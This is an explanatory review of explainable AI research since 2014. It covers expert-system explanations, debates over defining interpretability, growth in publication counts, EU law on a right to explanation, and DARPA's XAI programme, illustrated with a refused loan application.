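# Explainable AI research since 2014: DARPA's programme, the main explanation methods and the change in the research agenda

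## What does it mean to explain a model, and where did the subject stand in 2014?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns models learned from data, especially neural networks, which people call black boxes because their inner workings are so intricate. The name spread after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme with that title. The problem and some of the answers to it are much older.

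### One refused loan

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. Suppose a bank uses one to sort loan applications, each described by a row of numbers called features: late payments in the past year, debts as a share of income, and years of credit history. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a starting value to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability of repayment with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this example, the starting value is 2.0, each late payment subtracts 0.6, every ten percentage points of debt subtract 0.3, and each year of history adds 0.1. An applicant with two late payments, debts at 40 per cent of income and three years of history gets z = 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, a probability of about 0.48. The bank lends only above 0.6, so it refuses the loan. With one fewer late payment,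 the probability would have been about 0.62 and the bank would have approved it.

A training procedure set those weights, rather than anyone at the bank. It started from arbitrary values, compared the model's outputs with the outcomes of thousands of past loans, and repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the error. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO also trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

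A rule list is even easier to follow. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with more than one late payment, then refuse anyone whose debts exceed 45 per cent of income, and lend to everyone else. A decision tree uses similar rules but arranges them in branches.

A deep neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the features and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with those results, and so on up to the output. The number of late payments feeds into every unit, and the effect of one more late payment depends on all the other values in the row, so no single weight captures it. Even if the bank printed out all of the network's millions of weights, the applicant would not understand the decision any better. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues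 (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, distinguish algorithms that are opaque because their owners hide them from those that are too complex for a layperson to understand even when fully disclosed.

If the bank uses the rule list, the first line of the list explains the refusal. The rule list is interpretable by design, because its actual decision rule is simple enough for a person to follow. If the bank uses the network, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. An example is a table that credits each feature with a share of the score.

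Either kind can concern one prediction or the whole model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan application as its example of the "local" question, why the model made a particular decision. The "global" question is what patterns the model follows in general. The applicant mostly cares about the local question, but an inspector looking for discrimination needs to answer the global one, because the explanation for each rejection can seem reasonable even when the rejections together form a discriminatory pattern.

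An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model computed. Suppose the applicant's postcode drove the network's output, but the bank's letter gives late payments as the reason. The letter is plausible because late payments are a common-sense reason to refuse a loan, but an applicant who clears the late payments and reapplies will be refused again. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, as when it lists hundreds of small interactions and convinces nobody. Readers can judge plausibility at a glance, but checking faithfulness requires a test on the model itself, such as changing only the postcode and running the network again.

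### Expert systems and their printed rules

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. The best known, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford and advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. A typical rule was that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a revision of a 1977 paper, describes how the program recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried. A doctor could query this record with two commands, WHY and HOW. In a sample session, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply, with three facts about the organism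 already established and the hospital question still open. The HOW command showed which rule had established a fact, or printed "You said so" if the doctor had supplied it.

These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program printed the same rules it ran, but they were still disappointing. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule excludes tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug deposits in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule base didn't contain this reason, so a student could not learn it by repeatedly asking WHY. The program also could not justify the order of its questions, which often resulted only from trying the rules for a goal in numerical order.

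Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, found the same gap in a rule that prescribed two antibiotics together without stating that they work better in combination. In their prototype, users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program left out causal steps that were too elementary or too detailed for that level. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, made a similar criticism of the whole generation of systems, writing that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

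So a faithful explanation can fail its user. Clancey also recorded the opposite case. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had discredited that explanation, but it was still an excellent way to remember the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he faulted his earlier work for treating the program as an all-knowing expert that hands knowledge down to the user, when explanation is closer to a negotiation between the two.

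### Deep networks arrive

Hand-written rules proved too brittle for the real world, and models learned from data took their place. Most accounts single out the 2012 round of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which teams trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) records that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 the only deep network entered, AlexNet, won with 16.4 per cent. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes this as a turning point and reports that the network had 60 million parameters. The next year the vast majority of entries were, like AlexNet, convolutional networks, which scan an image for the same small patterns at every position. By 2015 the winning error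 was 3.57 per cent, against roughly 5 per cent for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Researchers' understanding of convolutional networks lagged well behind the networks' performance. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that there was "little insight" into how these networks achieved their results, and that without it, building better ones was a matter of trial and error. They traced a network's internal activity back to the pixels to show what in the image a given unit had responded to. They also covered parts of a picture and watched how the output changed. In the same year, Simonyan and colleagues computed gradient-based saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter most. This work helped engineers first, and researchers paid little attention to the people affected by a prediction.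 The team that won the 2013 contest, for example, used Zeiler and Fergus's technique to choose its network designs.

Other researchers wanted models that people could understand without a separate explanation. Lou and colleagues worked from 2012 on additive models, in which the score is a sum of curves, one per feature, that anyone can plot and inspect. Caruana and colleagues (2015) applied the approach to pneumonia patients. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham et al., 2015) reported short rule lists about as accurate as the leading algorithms of the day. The two groups of researchers had little to offer each other. Rule lists and additive models suit tables, where a column like "late payments" means something by itself. They are less useful for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself and a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark" would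 explain very little about the image.

### Two attempts to fix the vocabulary

Both camps said they wanted interpretability. Lipton objected that hardly anyone had defined it, yet researchers declared their models interpretable as if this needed no proof. He argued that people ask for an interpretation when what a model optimises differs from what its owners want. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law together, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to maximise.

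The stated motives look weaker when examined one at a time. If "trust" means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy figures supply it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with a model, understanding the model may bring that but serve no other purpose. Lipton thought it more useful to ask which cases a model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right. Researchers also hoped to infer causes from their models, but training only finds associations, so an interpretation can at most suggest hypotheses to test by experiment. On fairness, new European rules seemed to promise a right to explanation, but Lipton thought it an open question how anyone would prove such an explanation correct rather than "merely appeasing". To help our refused applicant, the explanation would have to make claims that he could check and contest, and Lipton found little published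 work on that.

He then divided the methods into transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it has three grades. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation from the input in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if one can prove properties of its training procedure, such as that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc interpretability covers whatever else one can extract from a finished model, including verbal explanations, pictures, local approximations and similar past cases.

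Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He accepted that linear models are algorithmically transparent, but one with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one built on heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

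His warning about post-hoc methods still holds. Human brains are black boxes too, and people justify their decisions after the fact. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or sex. Anyone who tunes an algorithm's explanations until users like them may, on purpose or by accident, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading, like the bank's letter about late payments.

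Lipton classified the claims people make about interpretability but ran no experiments and proposed no tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim addressed how to test it. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, so it depends partly on people and should be measured by studying them. They also argued that not every system needs explanation. Sorting letters by postal code doesn't, because mistakes have minor consequences, and neither does aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have studied it thoroughly. Explanation is needed when the statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which can be quantified, for example with error bars on the estimated position of a missile. A bank that wants "fair" lending cannot list every form of unfairness in advance, so it has to examine the reasons for its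 decisions as it makes them.

Their scheme has three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, loan officers would work through actual applications with and without the explanations, and the experimenter would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Ideally, the results would be compared with those from explanations written by human colleagues. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Given an application and an explanation, they might predict the model's output or say what would have to change to reverse it, or they might pick the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects and scores a formal proxy, such as the number of rules in a list.

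Each step down is easier to run and gives weaker evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a proxy mainly where studies with human subjects have already shown that it tracks understanding, and they ask that a paper's claims match the level of its tests. Human-grounded tasks also vary in strength. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer measures plausibility, so the false letter about late payments could easily win. It would be less likely to pass a test that asks people to predict the model's output, provided the test includes applicants who differ only in postcode.

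Neither paper settled the terminology. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) found many ways of distinguishing "interpretable" from "explainable" machine learning, and *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) points out that Biran and Cotton had given Lipton's two categories different names. DARPA preferred "explainable" partly to signal an interest in psychology. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and uses Lipton's three grades of transparency. Researchers also disagree about which models are interpretable. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) lists random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as inherently interpretable, while Gunning and Aha class them as opaque. Both views are defensible in Lipton's terms, because a person can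 read any one of the trees but can't hold several hundred in mind at once.

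## How fast did the field grow, and what drove it?

Researchers never agreed on a name for the field, so counts of its papers depend on the search term used. Most counts show rapid growth starting around 2018, but their totals differ greatly.

### Counting the papers

For *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, for several exact phrases. "Explainable artificial intelligence" returned two publications for 2017 and 22 for 2018. The yearly count then more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, from 934 to 1,274 in 2023 and 1,963 in 2024. Related phrases returned far fewer publications.

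| Phrase searched | Earlier count | Count for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 2 (2017) | 1,963 |
| "interpretable machine learning" | 4 (2014) | 960 |
| "trustworthy artificial intelligence" | 13 (2020) | 76 |
| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | 1 (2019) | 64 |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 (2022) | 23 |

A search for "interpretable artificial intelligence" finds one paper for every thirty under "explainable", so that phrase alone understates how much work was done on the subject. The count for mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal features and computations of networks, is low partly because much of that work first appeared on blogs and forums, which the index does not cover.

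A looser search of a different index, Scopus, finds many more papers. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) counted publications from 2014 to 2025 whose title, abstract or keywords contain both "machine learning" and "interpretable". They found 8,097 for 2025 alone, and 7,767 when they replaced "interpretable" with "interpretability". They date the sharp rise to about 2018. They also say "explainable" overtook "interpretable" in 2022, which seems inconsistent with their 2025 counts, where "interpretable" leads. A search like this includes any engineering paper that calls its model interpretable once in the abstract, so it measures the spread of the vocabulary better than the number of people who study explanation.

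Totals for the whole field vary just as much. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study of 4,781 Scopus publications and another of 13,961 Web of Science records.

The most careful yearly count for the early period comes from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. The reviewers searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", read the 606 results and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learned model. Only five of these appeared in 2014 and three in 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016, with a big jump in 2018. The reviewers found exponential growth, which earlier surveys had reported, only at some conferences, such as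 ICML, a major machine-learning venue.

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* extends the series past 2020 but uses a different search. It found three matching papers from 2005 to 2017, then 35 in 2018, 58 in 2019, 138 in 2020, 291 in 2021 and 493 in 2022.

AI research as a whole also grew rapidly. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That tenfold rise is somewhat inflated because one of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014. Explainability still grew faster. The twelve-conference review found an average of four papers a year in 2014 and 2015 and about 71 a year from 2016 to 2020. That is nearly eighteen times as many, though the multiple is so large mainly because the starting number was tiny. The general growth in AI research therefore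 explains only part of the increase in explainability papers.

### Who took part and where they met

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to avoid the keyword problem. Jacovi first ran an automatic search for papers that matched at least two terms from a list such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", then added papers from reading lists that other researchers had compiled by hand, selected others from the works that the collected papers cited most, and followed the citations further. This produced 5,199 papers up to December 2022. About 1,400 of them came from the reading lists and manual selection, so a search on terms alone misses many papers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a 2017 ICML paper, is among the five computer-science papers that computer scientists in the field cite most, yet its title contains none of the keywords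 used in the twelve-conference review.

Computer scientists wrote most of the collection and set the overall trend. Other disciplines contributed in bursts, with the largest relative growth in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and the number of medical papers grew exponentially. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data* shows similar growth on a small scale in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. Explainability papers in that area rose from fewer than ten a year before 2017 to 92 in 2022.

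Jacovi found that computer scientists cited the field's psychology papers more often than psychologists cited its computer science papers, while medical researchers cited the computer science papers more often than computer scientists cited the medical ones. Computer scientists seem to have borrowed ideas about explanation from psychology and supplied methods to medicine.

Even within AI, the early contributors came from several areas, not only deep learning. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, an early study, attributed about a third of the contributions to researchers in fuzzy logic. These researchers write rules whose conditions can be true to a degree, such as "if debt is fairly high, risk is high", and had long promoted such rules as readable.

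Several groups started their own meetings. The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning was held at NeurIPS in 2014. Its participants wanted institutions to answer for what their algorithms did. In 2018 the workshop grew into a separate conference that also attracts lawyers and social scientists. ICML hosted its first workshop on human interpretability in 2016, where Lipton presented his critique of the word "interpretability" and Goodman and Flaxman presented a paper that began a long dispute over European data law. David Aha, who later co-wrote an account of the DARPA programme with Gunning, helped organise a workshop on "explainable AI" at IJCAI in 2017. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who design and test software with the people who use it, mostly published at their own conferences.

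In 2019 the big technology companies released software based on this research. Microsoft released InterpretML, which included a version of the additive models that Caruana and colleagues had used on data from pneumonia patients. IBM followed with AI Explainability 360, Facebook with Captum, a library for networks built in its PyTorch framework, and Google with an explanation service for its cloud customers. Engineers could now produce feature scores with a few lines of code, without reading the underlying papers.

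The literature soon became too large for anyone to read in full. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reviews more than 70 earlier surveys, most of them from 2019 or later. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), another review of surveys, covers 58, including ten published in 2021 before its search ended that February.

### What all these papers contain

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should work out definitions and tests before producing more methods. To support this, they examined papers from the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023 and 2024, although their breakdown by conference includes ICLR 2025 and leaves out ICLR 2023. They searched the abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and their noun forms, then had a language model, Gemini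 2.5 Flash, decide whether each paper was mainly about explaining machine-learning models. For each of the 617 papers that remained, the language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the paper's claims.

Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 77 per cent of the papers as mainly proposing a new method. About 20 per cent were mainly theoretical, but only 11 per cent claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. On closer reading, they found that the theory usually addressed side issues. About 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11 per cent claimed to include a user study.

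Thirty-one per cent of the papers were about concept-based explanations, which use properties people recognise, such as stripes, instead of pixels. This group includes sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19 per cent and feature attribution, including saliency maps, for 18 per cent. A paper could count under more than one topic.

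The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences, a trend hidden in the averages. It increased from 18 to 23 per cent at NeurIPS and from 8 to 17 per cent at ICML between 2023 and 2024, and from 20 to 30 per cent at ICLR between 2024 and 2025. The share on feature attribution fell at NeurIPS and barely changed at ICML and ICLR.

These percentages are uncertain. The language model gave more than 12,000 answers, and the researchers checked 25 of them by hand. They agreed with 22, which is the reported 88 per cent. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70 and 96 per cent, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions are far too few to judge the model's accuracy on any single question. An error rate of 12 per cent matters little for a finding like 77 per cent, but it could seriously distort one like 11 per cent. The questions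 also concerned only what the papers claimed, so a paper with a poor test of faithfulness counted the same as one with a good test.

The figures also cover a broader literature than the one Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise. Their criticism is directed at post-hoc methods, and they treat interpretable-by-design models separately. Yet the language model classed half of the papers as mainly about interpretable-by-design models and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations.

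As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on two more specialised conferences from 2025. At CVPR, which covers computer vision, 79 of 2,871 papers were relevant, and at ACL, which covers language processing, 108 of 1,978 were. Even after a decade of growth, the subject made up about 3 and 5 per cent of papers at the two conferences. New methods dominated at both, though user studies were more common, at about 19 and 20 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are also more common in human-computer interaction, which their count leaves out.

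Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that a new explanation method has no agreed score to beat. They are replying to a defence of the many new methods, which is that deep learning engineers also found what worked long before anyone had a theory of it. Deep learning did have a score, they say, so everyone could see the progress when AlexNet cut the error rate on ImageNet. The growth figures don't answer this objection, because publication counts can rise whether or not the newer methods are better.

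The same paper reports a survey of people who had used explanation methods. Of 43 respondents, nine had used only interpretable models, and the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 70.6 per cent said they had used feature attribution in a recent project, and their 24 mentions of it covered 16 techniques. Only 11.8 per cent had used mechanistic interpretability. The methods in everyday use thus differed from those most common at conferences.

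The respondents' reasons for choosing a method suggest that the toolkits mattered partly because they made methods easier to use. About 53 per cent named ease of implementation or good documentation and 47 per cent named popularity, compared with 29 per cent who named rigorous research and testing. About 44 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had never checked whether theirs were correct. Still, about three-quarters said the method had helped them significantly or moderately.

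Thirty-four respondents are too few to represent a profession, and each one changes a percentage by about three points. About 71 per cent worked at universities and only 18 per cent in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who liked explanations may also have been more willing to answer.

### Did the law drive the growth?

Many papers credit European law with the field's rapid growth. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helped bring the field to prominence and led to exponential growth in methods, but they give no counts to support this.

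Jacovi found bursts of growth outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. EU regulation may have driven them, since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and applied it from May 2018, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. But DARPA also announced its programme in 2016 and funded it from 2017 to 2021, and LIME and SHAP, two methods that score the input features of almost any model, appeared in 2016 and 2017. Timing alone cannot separate the effects of regulation, DARPA's programme and the new methods.

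The GDPR's requirements were also unclear for years. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

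Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the law would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the predictions, for example which features count most in a loan decision. Feature attribution methods aim to provide this kind of explanation, so the argument strengthened the case for research on them.

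In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) denied that the GDPR created such a right, pointing out that recitals are not binding by themselves. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it out. Wachter and her colleagues read Articles 13 to 15 as requiring only a general description of how a system works, which a bank could write before receiving any applications. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

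Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable that person to exercise their rights. Our refused applicant cannot contest the bank's decision if all he knows is that the bank uses a neural network. They also rejected the sharp line between describing a system and explaining a decision, because a complete enough description lets one work out the result from the applicant's data.

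The EU Court of Justice has since moved a long way towards their position. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. That narrowed the gap left by the word "solely". Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The court held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs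 the company's interests against the customer's.

The word "actually" matters for explanation methods because it means an explanation must be faithful. The ban on unreadable formulas means a layperson must also be able to follow it. A layperson could follow the bank's false letter about late payments, but the letter would not be faithful.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, separately gives people the right to ask an organisation what role an AI system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions that the organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that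 are only partly automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act, so postponing them does not automatically postpone the right in Article 86. However, the rule that defines a high-risk system is in the same chapter as the duties, so it is uncertain whether a loan applicant can rely on Article 86 yet.

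Firm legal duties therefore arrived late. By the time the court ruled in 2025, the Web of Science was already adding nearly two thousand papers a year under "explainable artificial intelligence". If the law drove the earlier growth, it was because researchers expected a duty to explain, or used the prospect of one to justify their work in introductions and grant applications.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of the 34 respondents (8.8 per cent) named compliance with regulations as a goal. By comparison, 58.8 per cent named understanding patterns in data, the same share named enhancing trust, and 52.9 per cent named debugging or improving models. Fewer than a third intended their explanations for non-experts, who include most refused applicants. The sample was mostly academics, so it probably understates the pressure on banks and insurers, which have compliance departments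 and can be fined.

Citations support the same conclusion. Jacovi found that when the field's computer scientists cited law papers, 44 per cent of the citations were to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*. The measure is imperfect because the database classifies Goodman and Flaxman's paper as mathematics, where it is one of the works that the field's mathematical papers cite most.

The law most clearly affected which kind of explanation researchers studied. After denying that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, Wachter and Mittelstadt joined Chris Russell in proposing counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change in their data would have led to a different decision. In C-203/22 the court suggested that such information could be enough.

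## What did DARPA ask researchers to build?

DARPA funds research for the US military, mostly by paying universities and companies to do it. Highnam (2019), then its deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the agency took on a central role in AI a few years after it was founded in 1958.

DARPA formulated the explainable AI programme in 2015. It published its call for proposals, DARPA-BAA-16-53, on 10 August 2016 and gave researchers until 1 November to respond. Research began in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021. Writers count from different events, so they date the programme's start to 2015 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), 2016 (TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019) or May 2017 (Gunning and Aha). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017)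 includes the programme's earlier name, "Understanding Machine Intelligence".

A citation of "Gunning 2017" can refer to either of two documents. One is DARPA's web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, whose present text must be later than 2017 because it mentions demonstrations in May 2018. The other, described below, is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), a set of 36 slides that David Gunning, the programme's manager, prepared for an update in November 2017.

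### A user with six questions

Gunning starts with a user who has a task and six questions for the AI system involved. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single decision. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are about the system as a whole, so a list of the features behind one prediction would not answer them. The last question is "How do I correct an error?"

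Gunning's example of 2017 technology is a classifier that labels a photograph a cat, with a probability of 0.93, and gives no reason. The system he wanted would also report that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and show a picture of a distinguishing feature. The user could then answer all the questions except the sixth. There he promises only "I know why you erred", which is less than knowing how to correct the error. A loan officer, for example, might know that the bank's network gives too much weight to postcodes but have no way of changing it.

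The system has two parts. The explainable model makes the prediction or decision and supplies the material for an explanation. The explanation interface presents that material in a form people can use, such as a sentence, a highlighted image or a dialogue in which the user asks for more detail. DARPA wanted each team to develop the two together because it thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from combining machine learning with human-computer interaction (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA's 2016 call for proposals). At a meeting the day after the call was issued, Gunning told applicants to include specialists from both fields in every team (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning, 2016).

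The programme was meant for end users, people who depend on a system's output in their own work. DARPA's call gives two examples. An intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a program that searches huge collections of data needs to know why it picked out a particular activity. A test operator has to decide how to use a new autonomous vehicle on future missions. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an interview from the first phase of the research, Gunning described an operator who wants a debrief when an unmanned vehicle returns from a mission, explaining why it succeeded, failed or turned around. The military was planning for many such vehicles. Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016) places the programme within the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan in which teamwork between people and machines was key.

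Gunning and Aha later published DARPA's definition of an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. Even a model that is interpretable by design may not meet this definition. For example, a loan officer can follow every line of a rule list without learning which kinds of applicant it tends to misjudge.

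DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it signalled an interest in psychology and reflected the agency's aim of making systems easier to understand by having them give effective explanations.

### The chart and the three strategies

One of Gunning's slides charts the main machine-learning techniques by learning performance and explainability. It shows deep learning as the best-performing and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the most explainable but worse-performing. Neither axis has a scale, and Gunning cites no measurements for the positions. He labelled the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the chart is illustrative.

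The 2016 version of the chart labelled its vertical axis "Prediction Accuracy". "Learning Performance" is broader and also suits a system that learns to fly missions, which has no correct label to predict. DARPA also became a little less certain about the idea behind the chart. In its call for proposals, it stated that there is an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, but by 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" one.

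DARPA wanted to give future developers a range of techniques, some more accurate and some more explainable, rather than a single best one. It also wanted to make high-performing models easier to explain without losing much of their performance. Gunning drew three strategies for this on the chart.

Deep explanation means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it learns features people can understand or produces explanations itself. Gunning's example is a program that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and cites the black and white plumage and the red spot on the crown as its reasons. DARPA suggested training a second network to write such explanations, much as networks learn to caption photographs. No one would first have to work out what the features inside the original network mean. But the explanation could then be an accurate description of a woodpecker without showing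 how the classifier identified the bird, which might have depended on the tree trunk behind it.

A team could also train an interpretable model instead of a black box. DARPA's examples include the rule lists of Letham and colleagues, which are similar to the bank's rule list. A team led from the University of Texas at Dallas chose tractable probabilistic logic models, which combine logical rules with probabilities but still allow fast calculation. The team planned to use them to recognise activities in videos of cooking and laboratory work, and to let users correct the model and add their own background knowledge.

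In model induction, researchers experiment on any finished model to infer a simpler one. An engineer could apply this to the bank's network by submitting thousands of slightly altered loan applications, recording the outputs and fitting a short decision tree to them. DARPA's example was LIME, which builds its explanations from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Gunning told AFCEA that an induced model may not be the exact algorithm in the black box, and that it explains only what generally happens inside.

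DARPA also invited applicants to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. In the same year, Lipton warned researchers that plausible explanations can be misleading, a risk the call does not discuss.

### Testing explanations on people

DARPA set problems in two areas, each combining an important type of machine learning with a military job. In the first, data analytics, a classifier searches video, images and text for events of interest, such as a loading operation with two trucks. It explains why it did or did not recommend an item, and an analyst decides which items to report or pursue. These classifiers raise many false alarms and can become less accurate as the data change, and DARPA hoped that explanations would help analysts with both.

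In autonomy, a system learns to carry out simulated missions, for example with a drone, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results). It explains its behaviour in a review after the mission, and an operator decides which tasks to give it in future. DARPA was mainly interested in high-level decisions, such as a change of route, and much less in how the drone controlled its motors. Of the eleven teams building systems, five worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both.

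Gunning listed five ways to measure an explanation. The simplest is user satisfaction, which is how clear and useful people rate the explanation. Experimenters test a user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works, by asking them to judge the system's strengths and weaknesses and predict what it will do. Task performance is whether the explanation helps users make better decisions, and trust assessment is whether they rely on the system when they should. Correctability, which Gunning marked as "extra credit", is whether users can find and correct the system's errors. DARPA had already warned in its call for proposals that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

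These measures can conflict on the same explanation. The bank's false letter, for example, might score well on satisfaction but badly on the mental model. None of the five directly compares an explanation with what the AI model computes, so testers would discover an unfaithful explanation mainly when it caused users to make mistakes.

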